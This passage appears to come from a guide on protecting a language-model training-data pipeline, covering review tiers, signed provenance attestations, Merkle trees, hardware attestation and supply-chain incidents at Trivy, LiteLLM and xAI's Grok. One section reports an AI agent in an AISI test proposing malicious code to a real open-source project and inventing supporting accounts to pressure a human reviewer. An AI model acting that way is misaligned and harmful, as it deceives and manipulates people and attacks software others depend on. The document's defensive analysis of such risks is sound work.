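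Other studies describe the same pressure on reviewers. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported larger and more numerous pull requests. Adding an AI reviewer may increase the number further. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, submissions from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%.

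### An AI agent with invented supporters

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press for the code's approval, though nobody had instructed it to deceive people.

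Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Two accounts argued against him and, he later told Reuters, he began to doubt his conclusion, not realising that he was arguing with an AI. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help him evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

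AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside a test. It describes the margin in several cases as narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Review worked here partly by luck, because a stranger happened to look closely and persisted. The number of accounts in favour of the change was worthless as evidence. Adding independent reviewers improves the odds of catching a flaw. If each has a 21% chance of noticing it, as in the negative-number experiment, at least one of two reviewers will notice it 38% of the time, and at least one of three 51% of the time. The author's other accounts don't improve these odds, and they can make a real reviewer doubt a correct finding, as happened to Demir.

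Ana's team should therefore count approvals only from a short list of people whose identities it has confirmed outside GitHub. SLSA's two-party rule has the same effect because it requires trusted people. Approvals from a colleague's stolen account would still count. Comments from anyone else can be useful only for the evidence they contain. If one stranger objects and five approve, Ben should test the objection, as Demir did.

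The list doesn't protect Ben from persuasion. The agent needed only the maintainer's agreement, and it invented supporters to get it. A fixed comparison on the data helps here too, because its result doesn't depend on how many people urge him to merge.

### The Grok prompt change

A review rule is useful only if people can't bypass it. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a finished model before it answers. The altered prompt instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI said its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this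 incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old system prompt, because the edit hadn't changed the training data or the model. If someone made a similar edit to Ana's `prompt.txt`, the instruction would shape the examples and then the model trained on them. Restoring the file would correct the next dataset but not a model already trained on the last one. Users noticed the xAI edit within hours because a system prompt affects replies straight away, but the effects of a changed template might appear only after training, weeks later.

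xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The team was meant to catch problems that automatic systems missed. An unapproved prompt change had already caused trouble that February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

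In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI's explanation quoted a line from the system prompt that it held partly responsible. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI published on GitHub. xAI was copying them there by hand, and he urged it to automate this. Reviewers need to see the text that the system actually uses. Ana's CI job avoids the problem if it reads `prompt.txt` directly from the approved commit, because there is then no second copy to keep up to date.

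### Review without slowing research

Researchers often object that review slows them down, and this is partly true. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

Ana's experiments in the scratch folder avoid this delay. For changes that do reach the training data, the team can set the amount of review by risk:

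| Tier | Examples | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | Experiments that write only to the scratch folder | None |
| Light | Documentation that the script never reads | A quick look, or an AI review |
| Standard | Pass marks, mixing weights, wording in the template | Ben reads the change and the comparison |
| Full | A new generator, judge, package or outside source; any code that alters text after the judge has scored it | The same, plus a trial run and a second reviewer |

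A standard change should move up to full review if it alters any topic's share of the data by more than a fifth. Ana's pass mark would move up because it raises the share for file permissions from 0.2% to 0.9%.

The tiers depend on what a change can affect, because its length is a poor guide. Yang and colleagues advise putting more review effort into complex pull requests, which makes sense for finding ordinary bugs. But the pass mark and most of the other settings can each be changed in one line, and the team would miss those changes if it approved every one-line change without review. The team should agree on the tiers in advance and have the CI job assign them based on which files changed, so that an author in a hurry can't label a change "light".

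Small pull requests are still worth the extra effort, because both people and AI reviewers do worse on large ones. Ana should submit a new template and a new filter separately, even if she plans to use both in the same run. Then, if a topic's share of the data doubles, Ben can tell which edit caused it.

Before the full run, he should then compare everything now on `main` with the version that produced the last approved dataset. This catches changes that are harmful only in combination, as well as gradual drift. For example, five edits that each raise a topic's share by 15% would all stay under the limit of a fifth, but together they would double the topic's share.

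The final comparison takes much less time than the run. Suppose the run takes two days and Ben spends an hour reading 60 examples. If he catches 60% of serious mistakes, the hour saves time on average as long as more than about one run in 29 would otherwise have to start again. This estimate leaves out the worse case, in which nobody notices the mistake and the team trains a model on the data.

When Ben is away, Ana can keep working by training a small test model on examples from the scratch folder.

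## Making training accept only data from approved code

Ben has approved Ana's change and it is now on `main`, but the training job reads whatever files are in the data folder. If a colleague copied in 50,000 examples from a notebook, or a thief overwrote file 317, the job would train on that data. The signed commits and Ben's approval protect the model only if something checks that the data came from the code he approved.

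The CI job therefore has to record what it ran and what it wrote, and the training job has to refuse any data that doesn't match such a record.

### Fixing the inputs

The CI job starts on a fresh machine, fetches the approved commit by its full identifier, checks the commit signatures and rejects any setting given on the command line. It should then check the manuals, the Python packages, the generator and the judge against known hashes, because somebody can change what a name or version number refers to.

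In March 2026 attackers did this to Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run in their CI jobs through an add-on called trivy-action. Users usually choose a version of the add-on by its tag, a name that points to a commit. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to repoint 76 of the 77 version tags to malicious commits. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Aquasecurity/Trivy package* (2026) gives the same count and adds that the attackers replaced all seven tags of a companion add-on. A project that used one of these tags ran the malicious code at its next CI run, even though its own repository had not changed. The code stole passwords and keys and then ran the normal scan, so the output looked right.

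To make each fake commit, the attackers took the newest version of trivy-action, replaced one script, and copied the author, dates and message from the commit the tag had previously pointed to. The fakes lacked the GitHub signatures that the originals had. Some were also dated 2021 or 2022 but had a parent commit from March 2026, which is impossible in a genuine commit history.

Only tag 0.35.0 kept its original commit. Aqua Security credits GitHub's "immutable releases" setting in one place. In another it explains that the tag already pointed to the commit the attackers were building on, so they had reason to leave it alone. It also warns that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the repointed tags, and recommends using the full commit identifier:

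```
# A tag, which someone can repoint
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@VERSION

# A full commit identifier, which always means the same files
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1
```

Programmers call this pinning. It guarantees that the files stay the same, but someone still has to check that they are harmless before pinning them.

### A release with no matching source

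One project that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, a Python library for calling many companies' language models through one interface. Ana could easily have used it in `generate.py`. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame their CI setup, which installed Trivy without pinning it, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived release credentials there. The compromised scanner could therefore read the credentials for PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. PyPI's incident report also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

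On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers apparently bypassed the project's release process by uploading directly to PyPI. No malicious code reached `main`, so reviewing every commit there would have revealed nothing wrong. This malware stole credentials, but it could also have altered the text passing through the library, in which case Ana's approved script would have written bad examples.

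Comparing a release with its source code can expose this kind of attack. After the incident, LiteLLM downloaded its earlier releases, computed their hashes and compared their contents with the corresponding Git commits. It published a table of the results, which lists, for example, version 1.82.6 as matching commit `38d477507dad`. The two malicious releases would have failed this comparison because their harmful code was never on `main`.

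Ana's CI job can run the same comparison whenever she updates a package. It unpacks the release, fetches the commit that the release supposedly came from, and lists any files that differ or appear only in the release. Packaging tools add some files of their own, so Ben will have to look through the list. Once he is satisfied, Ana pins the version and its hash:

```
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e...
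```

The version number alone isn't enough, because someone with a stolen token could upload another file to an old release. Willison quotes a July 2026 PyPI announcement that the index now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions. Even a one-day wait would have kept Ana from installing either malicious release, though it would delay urgent security fixes.

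`settings.yaml` should also identify the generator model exactly. If it asks a hosted service for the `latest` version, the provider decides which model that is on the day of the run. Ana should choose a dated version or, better, run an open model whose files she can hash.

### Recording what the job wrote

When the script has finished, the pipeline hashes each of the 1,024 files and writes the results to a manifest:

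```
9b1f04...  data-0001.jsonl
c27ae8...  data-0002.jsonl
```

The full manifest has 1,024 such lines and takes up about 84 kilobytes. It shows what the files contained but not where they came from. For that the pipeline writes a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which code, inputs and system produced them. A common format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps by which a piece of software was made. Ana's attestation might look like this:

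```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "manifest.txt", "digest": {"sha256": "5d0c7a..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "generate-dataset v1",
      "externalParameters": {"branch": "main", "overrides": []},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "repository", "digest": {"gitCommit": "e41b09..."}},
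        {"name": "settings.yaml", "digest": {"sha256": "77f3c2..."}},
        {"name": "manuals.tar", "digest": {"sha256": "0a96de..."}},
        {"name": "packages.txt", "digest": {"sha256": "b8825f..."}},
        {"name": "generator-weights", "digest": {"sha256": "3ce410..."}},
        {"name": "judge-weights", "digest": {"sha256": "f1d76b..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "ci-main"}}
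  }
}
```

The example shortens the hashes, and a real file has full web addresses in place of the type names and the builder's `id`. The `subject` is what the statement describes, here the manifest, whose hash indirectly covers all 1,024 files. The `predicate` holds the claims about the subject. The commit identifier already covers `settings.yaml`, but a separate entry makes the settings easier to compare between runs.

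`generate.py` must not be able to access the key that signs the attestation. If the script and the key were on the same machine, a malicious package could change the examples and then sign a manifest for them. LiteLLM's shared CI environment exposed its release credentials in a similar way. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider provenance useful for security only if a trusted system creates it during the build, in an environment protected from interference.

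Ana's team should therefore use a second, much smaller job for signing. Once the generation job has lost its permission to write to the folder, the signing job hashes the files itself. It gets the commit and branch from the CI service, because a tampered script could report false ones.

### The check before training

The training job then runs a check like this one, where `require` stops the job if a condition is false:

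```
att = verify_signature("attestation.json", signer="ci-main")
require(att.commit == approved_commit)
require(att.branch == "main" and att.overrides == [])
require(att.inputs == approved_inputs)
require(sha256("manifest.txt") == att.subject)

for name, expected in read("manifest.txt"):
    copy(name, "local/")
    require(sha256("local/" + name) == expected)

train("local/")
```

The first line requires a particular signer because anyone can make a valid signature with their own key. The second line stops an attacker from restoring last month's dataset, which has a genuine attestation but may contain examples that the team has since removed.

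The loop copies only the files listed in the manifest. The usual command for checking a list of hashes, `sha256sum -c`, ignores files that aren't on the list, so an attacker could add a 1,025th file if the training program read everything in the shared folder. Copying also prevents someone from swapping a file after the check. The `local/` folder has to be empty at the start, and no other account should be able to write to it.

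The check takes little time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a model of about 8.6 gigabytes on an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds, a rate of about 330 megabytes per second. If Ana's examples average 2,000 bytes, her dataset is 2 gigabytes and takes about six seconds to hash. Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens, at four bytes each, would take about 57 hours at the same rate, but a developer could split the files among 1,000 processors and finish in under four minutes.

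Anyone who can edit a training job can delete a check inside it, so the check belongs in the service that starts training jobs. Google has a company-wide rule of this kind for its production software, called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that runs Google's jobs. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, it runs a program only if several people have reviewed the code and an approved, hardened system has built it. The rule also requires tamper-evident provenance and prevents anyone from changing a job's configuration alone. Google introduced these requirements gradually over about a decade and published a version for other organisations in 2021 as SLSA.

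Google's protection for data was less complete when Chaudhuri and colleagues described it in April 2024. Its catalogue gave each dataset version a unique identifier and recorded its SHA-256 hash, so the company could trace which version a job had read. But these records did not yet establish that nobody had tampered with the data, and Google was still investigating dataset signatures.

Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that a training job declare its inputs and outputs in advance and run in a sandbox that blocks access to everything else. This would also help Ana's team, because without it someone could start the job with a verified dataset and then feed in extra examples from another folder.

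### Merkle trees

A manifest suits a program that reads every file. But sometimes a program needs to check one file, or even one example, without the whole list. For instance, Ben might want to show an auditor that a disputed example was in the dataset. A Merkle tree keeps this check short by combining all the hashes into one.

The CI job starts with the 1,024 file hashes and joins them in pairs. If H is the hash function, each pair gives a new hash

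P = H(left, right)

This leaves 512 hashes. The job pairs those to get 256, then 128, and so on. After ten rounds in total, one hash remains, called the root, which the job signs.

To check file 317, Ben's auditor needs the file, the signed root and one hash from each round:

- the hash of file 318;
- the combined hash of files 319 and 320;
- the combined hash of files 313 to 316;
- seven more, each covering twice as many files as the last, ending with the combined hash of files 513 to 1,024.

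The auditor hashes file 317, combines the result with each of the ten hashes in turn and compares the final value with the root. At 32 bytes each, the ten hashes take up 320 bytes, while the full list would take 32,768. In general, checking one of N items takes log₂ N hashes, rounded up. Checking one of Ana's million examples takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The full list would take 32 megabytes.

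Changing any file changes the root, because the new hash alters every combined hash above it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe how finely to record data as an open question. The options range from recording only the dataset's address to using a structure such as a Merkle tree, which covers every example and can show whether a particular one was part of the training data. For a training job that reads all 1,024 files, a tree gives no more protection than a plain manifest, so Ana's team can start with a manifest.

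### Valid signatures on bad data

Suppose `generate.py` already contained the line that inserts a sentence into one example in every 4,000 when the CI job ran. The script would write the 250 altered examples, and the signing job would hash them along with the rest. The training job would find a valid signature and 1,024 matching hashes. A signed manifest shows that the files haven't changed since the signing job read them, so it can't reveal earlier problems.

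The defence that Dahme proposes in *Poisoned Acoustics*, the study in which relabelled trucks became cars, has this weakness. After the pipeline has made the spectrograms, it builds a Merkle tree with one leaf per recording:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of the audio, hash of the spectrogram)

The pipeline signs the root, and the training program stops if the data don't match it. If someone changes a label from "truck" to "car" after signing, the root computed from the data changes and training stops.

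But Dahme's imagined attacker can also change the label files and the spectrogram code, which the pipeline uses before it builds the tree. A label changed at that stage becomes part of the leaf, and the pipeline signs the result. Signatures on earlier stages expose changes made between stages, but not false labels signed by a compromised labelling company, which is one of the attackers Dahme considers. Dahme's conclusion that cryptographic checks are "the only reliable defenses" is therefore too strong. The separate scores for each class that Dahme also recommends would catch the relabelling.

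Naming the commit in the attestation closes part of this gap, because the training job can then insist on code that Ben has approved.

| What happened | Signed manifest alone | Manifest and provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone overwrote file 317 after signing | Caught | Caught |
| The CI job ran an unreviewed branch | Missed | Caught, by the commit and branch |
| Someone started the run with a pass mark of 0.2 | Missed | Caught, by the list of overrides |
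| Someone replaced a manual before the run | Missed | Caught, if the team had approved the old hash |
| Ben approved a harmful line | Missed | Missed |
| Malware on the CI machine changed the examples before signing | Missed | Missed |

Quantum computers could eventually forge the signatures in common use today, so Dahme signs with ML-DSA-65, a newer method designed to resist them. That resistance matters if someone must still be able to trust the record in ten years, but it is less urgent for Ana's training job, which checks the signature within days.

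### Data that nobody can regenerate exactly

With ordinary software, a second team can often test a provenance claim by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing hashes. If the CI machine had added something to the program, the hashes would differ. This check rarely works for text written by a language model.

Even a fixed model with a fixed random seed can give different answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

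Small differences like this make file hashes useless for comparing runs. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently. About 97% of answers would be identical in both runs. But for a file of 977 examples to have the same hash, every answer in it must match, and the chance of that is

0.9999^(300 × 977) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³

So practically every file would fail the comparison, even with nothing wrong. The team has three practical alternatives.

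| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Store every reply from the generator and judge | That the later steps processed the replies correctly | It can't show which model wrote the replies |
| Record the model version, its hash and the seed | Which model to use for a rerun | A hosted model may change or disappear |
| Rerun a sample and compare statistics | Large shifts in topics, lengths or refusals | It misses a few hundred altered examples |

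**Storing the replies** is the most useful measure and takes little space. The roughly 3.1 million candidates take up about 6 gigabytes at 2,000 bytes each. Filtering and formatting involve no further model calls, so a second machine can repeat those steps on the stored replies and should get the same 1,024 files. The files would differ if someone had inserted a sentence after the judge scored the answers, even without changing the approved code.

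**Recording the model and seed** lets Ben do a useful rerun if he compares individual examples. With the figures above, about 30,000 of the million examples would differ by chance. If malware on the CI machine had altered 250 others, nearly all of those would differ too. Reading about 360 of the mismatched examples would give Ben a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered, whereas he would have to read about 12,000 from the whole dataset for the same chance. He would also have the old and new answers side by side, which makes an inserted sentence much easier to notice. Rerunning a tenth of the data would be enough. However, if the approved code contained a harmful line, the rerun would reproduce its effects, so the comparison wouldn't reveal them.

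**Comparing statistics** works even when the provider has retired the exact model, as long as a similar one is available.

Ana's team should always store the replies and record which model it used. A rerun is worthwhile when the team has reason to distrust the machine that produced the data.

### Model signing

Ana's team doesn't have to write all the signing software itself. The Open Source Security Foundation has a project for signing AI models, and Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of its library in April 2025. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the library hashes every file in a model's folder and puts the hashes into an in-toto statement. It wraps the statement and its signature in an envelope, then adds the certificate or public key that a user needs to check the signature.

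Red Hat demonstrates this with an IBM model, Granite 3.2. After signing the folder, it deletes the file `config.json` and checks again, and the library reports a signature mismatch.

Signing the whole folder once is safer than signing each file separately. If Ana signed her 1,024 files individually, an attacker could replace this month's file 317 with last month's, whose signature would still be valid. Red Hat makes the same point about models, whose parts users could mix and match if each part were signed separately.

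The library works on a folder of files, so it could probably sign Ana's dataset as it is. At the 2025 release, Google described datasets as a future extension, along with fuller records of how a model was made. It also said that signing protects users only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If someone tampered with the model before the developer signed it, the signature would still be valid.

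Getting developers to sign may be harder than building the tool. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already let them sign uploads with GPG keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few did, probably because managing the keys was too much work. The new library lets them sign through Sigstore using an existing account.

### Attestation from the hardware

Checking signatures and hashes can't expose malware that changes the examples on the CI machine before signing. Comparing the data with a rerun can, but the team has to pay to generate the examples again. In *Atlas*, an Intel Labs project, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) try to prevent such changes with a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor keeps separate from other programs, including those of the company that owns the server. The processor also computes a hash of the software it loads there and can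 sign that hash.

Atlas hashes the inputs and outputs of each stage, from data preparation to deployment. At the end of a stage, it signs the hashes with a key generated inside the protected area. Each attestation also includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a checker can trace a model back to its data. A missing step, a step out of order or an unauthorised operator should show up as a break in this chain.

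In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to the time taken to fine-tune two small language models. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws, and they exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from a processor's timing or power use. They note that support for attesting GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, was still incomplete.

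Atlas would make it much harder for the owner of Ana's rented server to alter her data. It would protect her less against a malicious Python package, because her own script would load the package into the protected area. The processor would correctly report the package's hash, but Ana would still have to know that the package was malicious.

### Checking data on the GPU

A file can also change between the check and its use, so Ana's training job makes a local copy. Copying a very large dataset may be too slow. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi instead hash each example as it arrives in the GPU's memory.

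The difficulty is that training programs shuffle the examples, and an ordinary hash of the dataset depends on their order. Sentry hashes each example separately and adds up the results. If h(xᵢ) is the hash of example i, the hash of the dataset is

L = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(x_N) mod q

where "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The sum is the same in any order, so the GPU can keep a running total while it trains. When it has read the last example, the program compares the total with the one the data provider signed.

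Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images and about 40,000 short texts. With 32 examples per batch, the check took 13% of the data-processing time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% on an ordinary processor. The check requires an NVIDIA GPU and assumes that the provider's signing software and the user's checking software are both secure.

The design has two drawbacks for Ana. The total is complete only after the GPU has read the whole dataset, so if any examples are bad, the model has already trained on them and she would have to discard it. The sum also ignores order, so it can't reveal an attack that works by reordering the examples.

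Sentry's 512-bit total may also be too short to withstand an attacker who can alter many examples, because the attacker can search for a combination with the right total. In 2002 the cryptographer David Wagner showed that sums of hashes need about 1,600 bits for even modest security against this kind of search.

### Proving the training itself

Suppose a hospital pays a company to fine-tune a model, and the company can't reveal its training data. The hospital could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system.

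Before training, the company publishes the root of a Merkle tree over its data, a hash of the starting model and a list of training rules. It then proves, for every training step, that the examples came from the published tree and that the program updated the model according to the rules. The system combines these proofs into one, which the hospital can check without seeing the examples.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on how many numbers the training adjusted. The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took 0.18 seconds to check. Training once on Ana's million examples in batches of 64 would take 15,625 steps, and proving them at 16.8 seconds each would take about three days.

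These figures need confirmation. The description of the experiments doesn't name the language model, even though the computation needed for a proof depends heavily on the model's size. The step counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 10,000 steps in one pass through the data, but its largest main training set has 200,000 examples, or only 3,125 batches of 64.

| | What it guarantees | Reported cost | What the user must trust |
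|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | The recorded software and inputs produced the files | Less than 8% extra training time | The processor, the keys, and the services that store and check the records |
| Sentry | The data on the GPU match what the provider signed | 5% to 13% of data-processing time | The provider, the keys and the checking software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model came from the published data and rules | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | The cryptography and the proof software |

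The hospital would still not know whether the data were good. A company could commit to a dataset with 250 bad examples, train on it as promised and produce a valid proof. Ana and Ben can inspect their own data and code, so they have little reason to pay for such a proof.

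## When a trusted account is stolen or misused

Ana's pipeline now checks which key signed a commit, which account approved it and which job wrote the data. Each check identifies a credential, such as a token or a private key. If a thief sends Ana's token to GitHub, the server responds as it would to her. A check that relies only on a credential to identify who made a change therefore can't distinguish the thief from Ana. The checks that still work either require something the thief doesn't have, such as a second person's agreement, or examine the change itself.

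### Tokens, keys, laptops and people

A thief who copies Ana's access token from a log file can push to her branches and open pull requests in her name. If the token's permissions allow it, the thief can also approve Ben's pull requests, because an approval on GitHub is only an API request from an authenticated account. But the signature check and the need for Ben's approval still keep the thief's commits off `main`. An administrator's token is much more dangerous, because a thief can use it to switch off those rules.

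A thief who has Ana's signing key but not her login can make commits that Ben's computer accepts as hers, but can't push them. Once Ana learns of the theft, the team removes her old key from its list. The team can't tell from commit dates which of her signatures predate the theft, so it also needs a record of when each commit arrived, kept by a system the thief doesn't control.

Losing the key that signs the dataset's attestation would be worse than losing Ana's key. A thief who had that key and could write to storage could upload a false dataset and sign a manifest that names the approved commit as its source. Ben wouldn't notice, because the repository wouldn't change. Rerunning a sample on another machine could still expose the false examples.

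Malware on Ana's laptop can get her to sign an altered file, even if her security key requires a touch. Ben won't discover this by asking her whether she made a commit that morning, because she did make one. He can still catch the change by reading it on his own laptop. This protection is weaker if the same management program can install software on both laptops, because whoever controls that program can also control what Ben sees.

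Finally, Ana might want to alter the data herself. She already has every credential she needs, as the ByteDance intern did, and nobody has a reason to revoke them. Only Ben's judgement and tests on the data could stop her. The records would at least show the right person's name, which may deter an employee more than it deters an anonymous thief.

| | Stolen token | Stolen signing key | Controlled laptop | Bad faith |
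|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a security key at login help? | No, the thief skips the login | Yes | No | No |
| Does a required signature help? | Yes, if the key is elsewhere | No | No | No |
| Does Ben's approval help? | Yes | Yes, for changes to the code | Yes, if his machine is clean | Yes, unless he is fooled or takes part |
| First response | Cancel the token | Remove the key from the list | Disconnect the laptop and replace every credential on it | Suspend the person's access |

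Comparing the old and new data can help in all four cases because it doesn't depend on who made the change, but it can miss a small alteration.

### The LiteLLM attack of October 2026

LiteLLM, the Python library compromised in March, was attacked again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account.

On 27 May someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents open pull requests. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit with a force push and recognized that the exposed keys had to be revoked, but they never revoked the master key. Overwriting the commit didn't make the key safe, because someone might have copied it while it was public.

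An attacker used the key to enter the platform on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests, and the one it held belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. Nobody had narrowed the token's permissions or given the agents their own account, so the attacker gained an owner's control over every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but Wang explains that this doesn't apply to tokens of this type, which GitHub issues after a two-factor login.

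The attacker next added commits to branches of internal repositories. These triggered CI jobs that sent out any secrets they could read, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. This took about a minute, and the attacker soon deleted the records of the runs, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026).

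The attacker could use several identities to make a change look like ordinary teamwork. LiteLLM publishes its software from a separate releaser repository. The attacker tried to make this repository take the package from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the genuine `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen. LiteLLM tightly restricted approvals there, so the attacker couldn't get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to lift the restrictions and pushed the change.

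The release still needed approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and an account locked to a physical device in the office approves it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

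The table combines the times given by Wang and The Hacker News for 21 October.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the source |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images (packaged copies ready to run) appear |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
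| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | The last malicious images come down from Docker Hub |

The release went out at about 4:40 a.m. California time. Removing the images took longer partly because staff had to wake the few people with access to that registry, although restricting access is usually good practice.

The Python package was available for an hour and 43 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims could be much smaller, because one organisation's automatic systems may download a package many times. The malware stole credentials, and within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they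 gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### Where the attack could have stopped

LiteLLM's first report said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that parts of that report were inaccurate, and its full account gives little evidence that the controls were independent. The owner's token gave the attacker access to the engineers' tokens and the ability to lift the approval rules.

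Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this attack route. Giving the agents their own account, limited to opening pull requests, would also have blocked it, because the token the attacker found couldn't have changed any rules.

The restricted approvals stopped the attacker until they were removed with the owner's token. This suggests that such a rule can stop an attacker who has stolen an ordinary account, but not one who has stolen an administrator's.

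Keeping the office device might not have been enough because, as Wang acknowledges, the attacker could have used an owner's token to relax or remove that rule too. The company believes the attacker used separate identities to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs. If so, keeping the device would have forced the attacker to make one more visible change, but that would have helped only if somebody was monitoring the logs.

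The company had time to react, because the attacker began overriding branch protection 91 minutes before the release appeared. An alarm that woke an engineer at 10:08 (3:08 a.m. in California) could have prevented the release. The engineers' tokens had been stolen 11 days earlier, on a Saturday afternoon, so an alert about secrets leaving the CI system would have given the company much longer.

### LiteLLM's changes since the attack

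Wang describes how LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. It then assumed that the attacker had copied every credential LiteLLM owned, and began revoking them all, including those for outside services. Revoking them all is disruptive, but it avoids having to work out which ones the attacker found.

LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images on 23 October. In mid-November it switched to keyless signing, which uses temporary keys much as gitsign does. Keyless signing wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker made the genuine pipeline sign the release, and that pipeline could have got a valid temporary certificate too.

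The company's earlier improvements had a similar gap. After the March attack, LiteLLM moved to a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates. That made sense because a compromised scanner had been able to read the release credentials. In October the attacker didn't need to steal those credentials, since an owner could choose what the pipeline published.

On 2 November LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version. The schedule matters for security because the office rule was relaxed in response to the push for frequent releases.

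The security company Trail of Bits also finished reviewing LiteLLM's code in November, and LiteLLM said it would publish the resulting fixes over the following three to four weeks. The fixes should remove flaws in the product, but the October attacker used stolen credentials and did not need a flaw in the library.

### From a software release to a dataset

The LiteLLM attack targeted a software release, so applying the example to training data is an inference. The attacker apparently wanted credentials and access to AI models. The company's account includes no sign that the attacker tried to change what a model learned.

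An attacker could use the same route against Ana's pipeline, though. With an administrator's token, they could point the CI job at a lookalike repository containing an altered `generate.py`. The job would write a million examples, and the signing job would sign their manifest with a genuine signature, like the one on LiteLLM's release.

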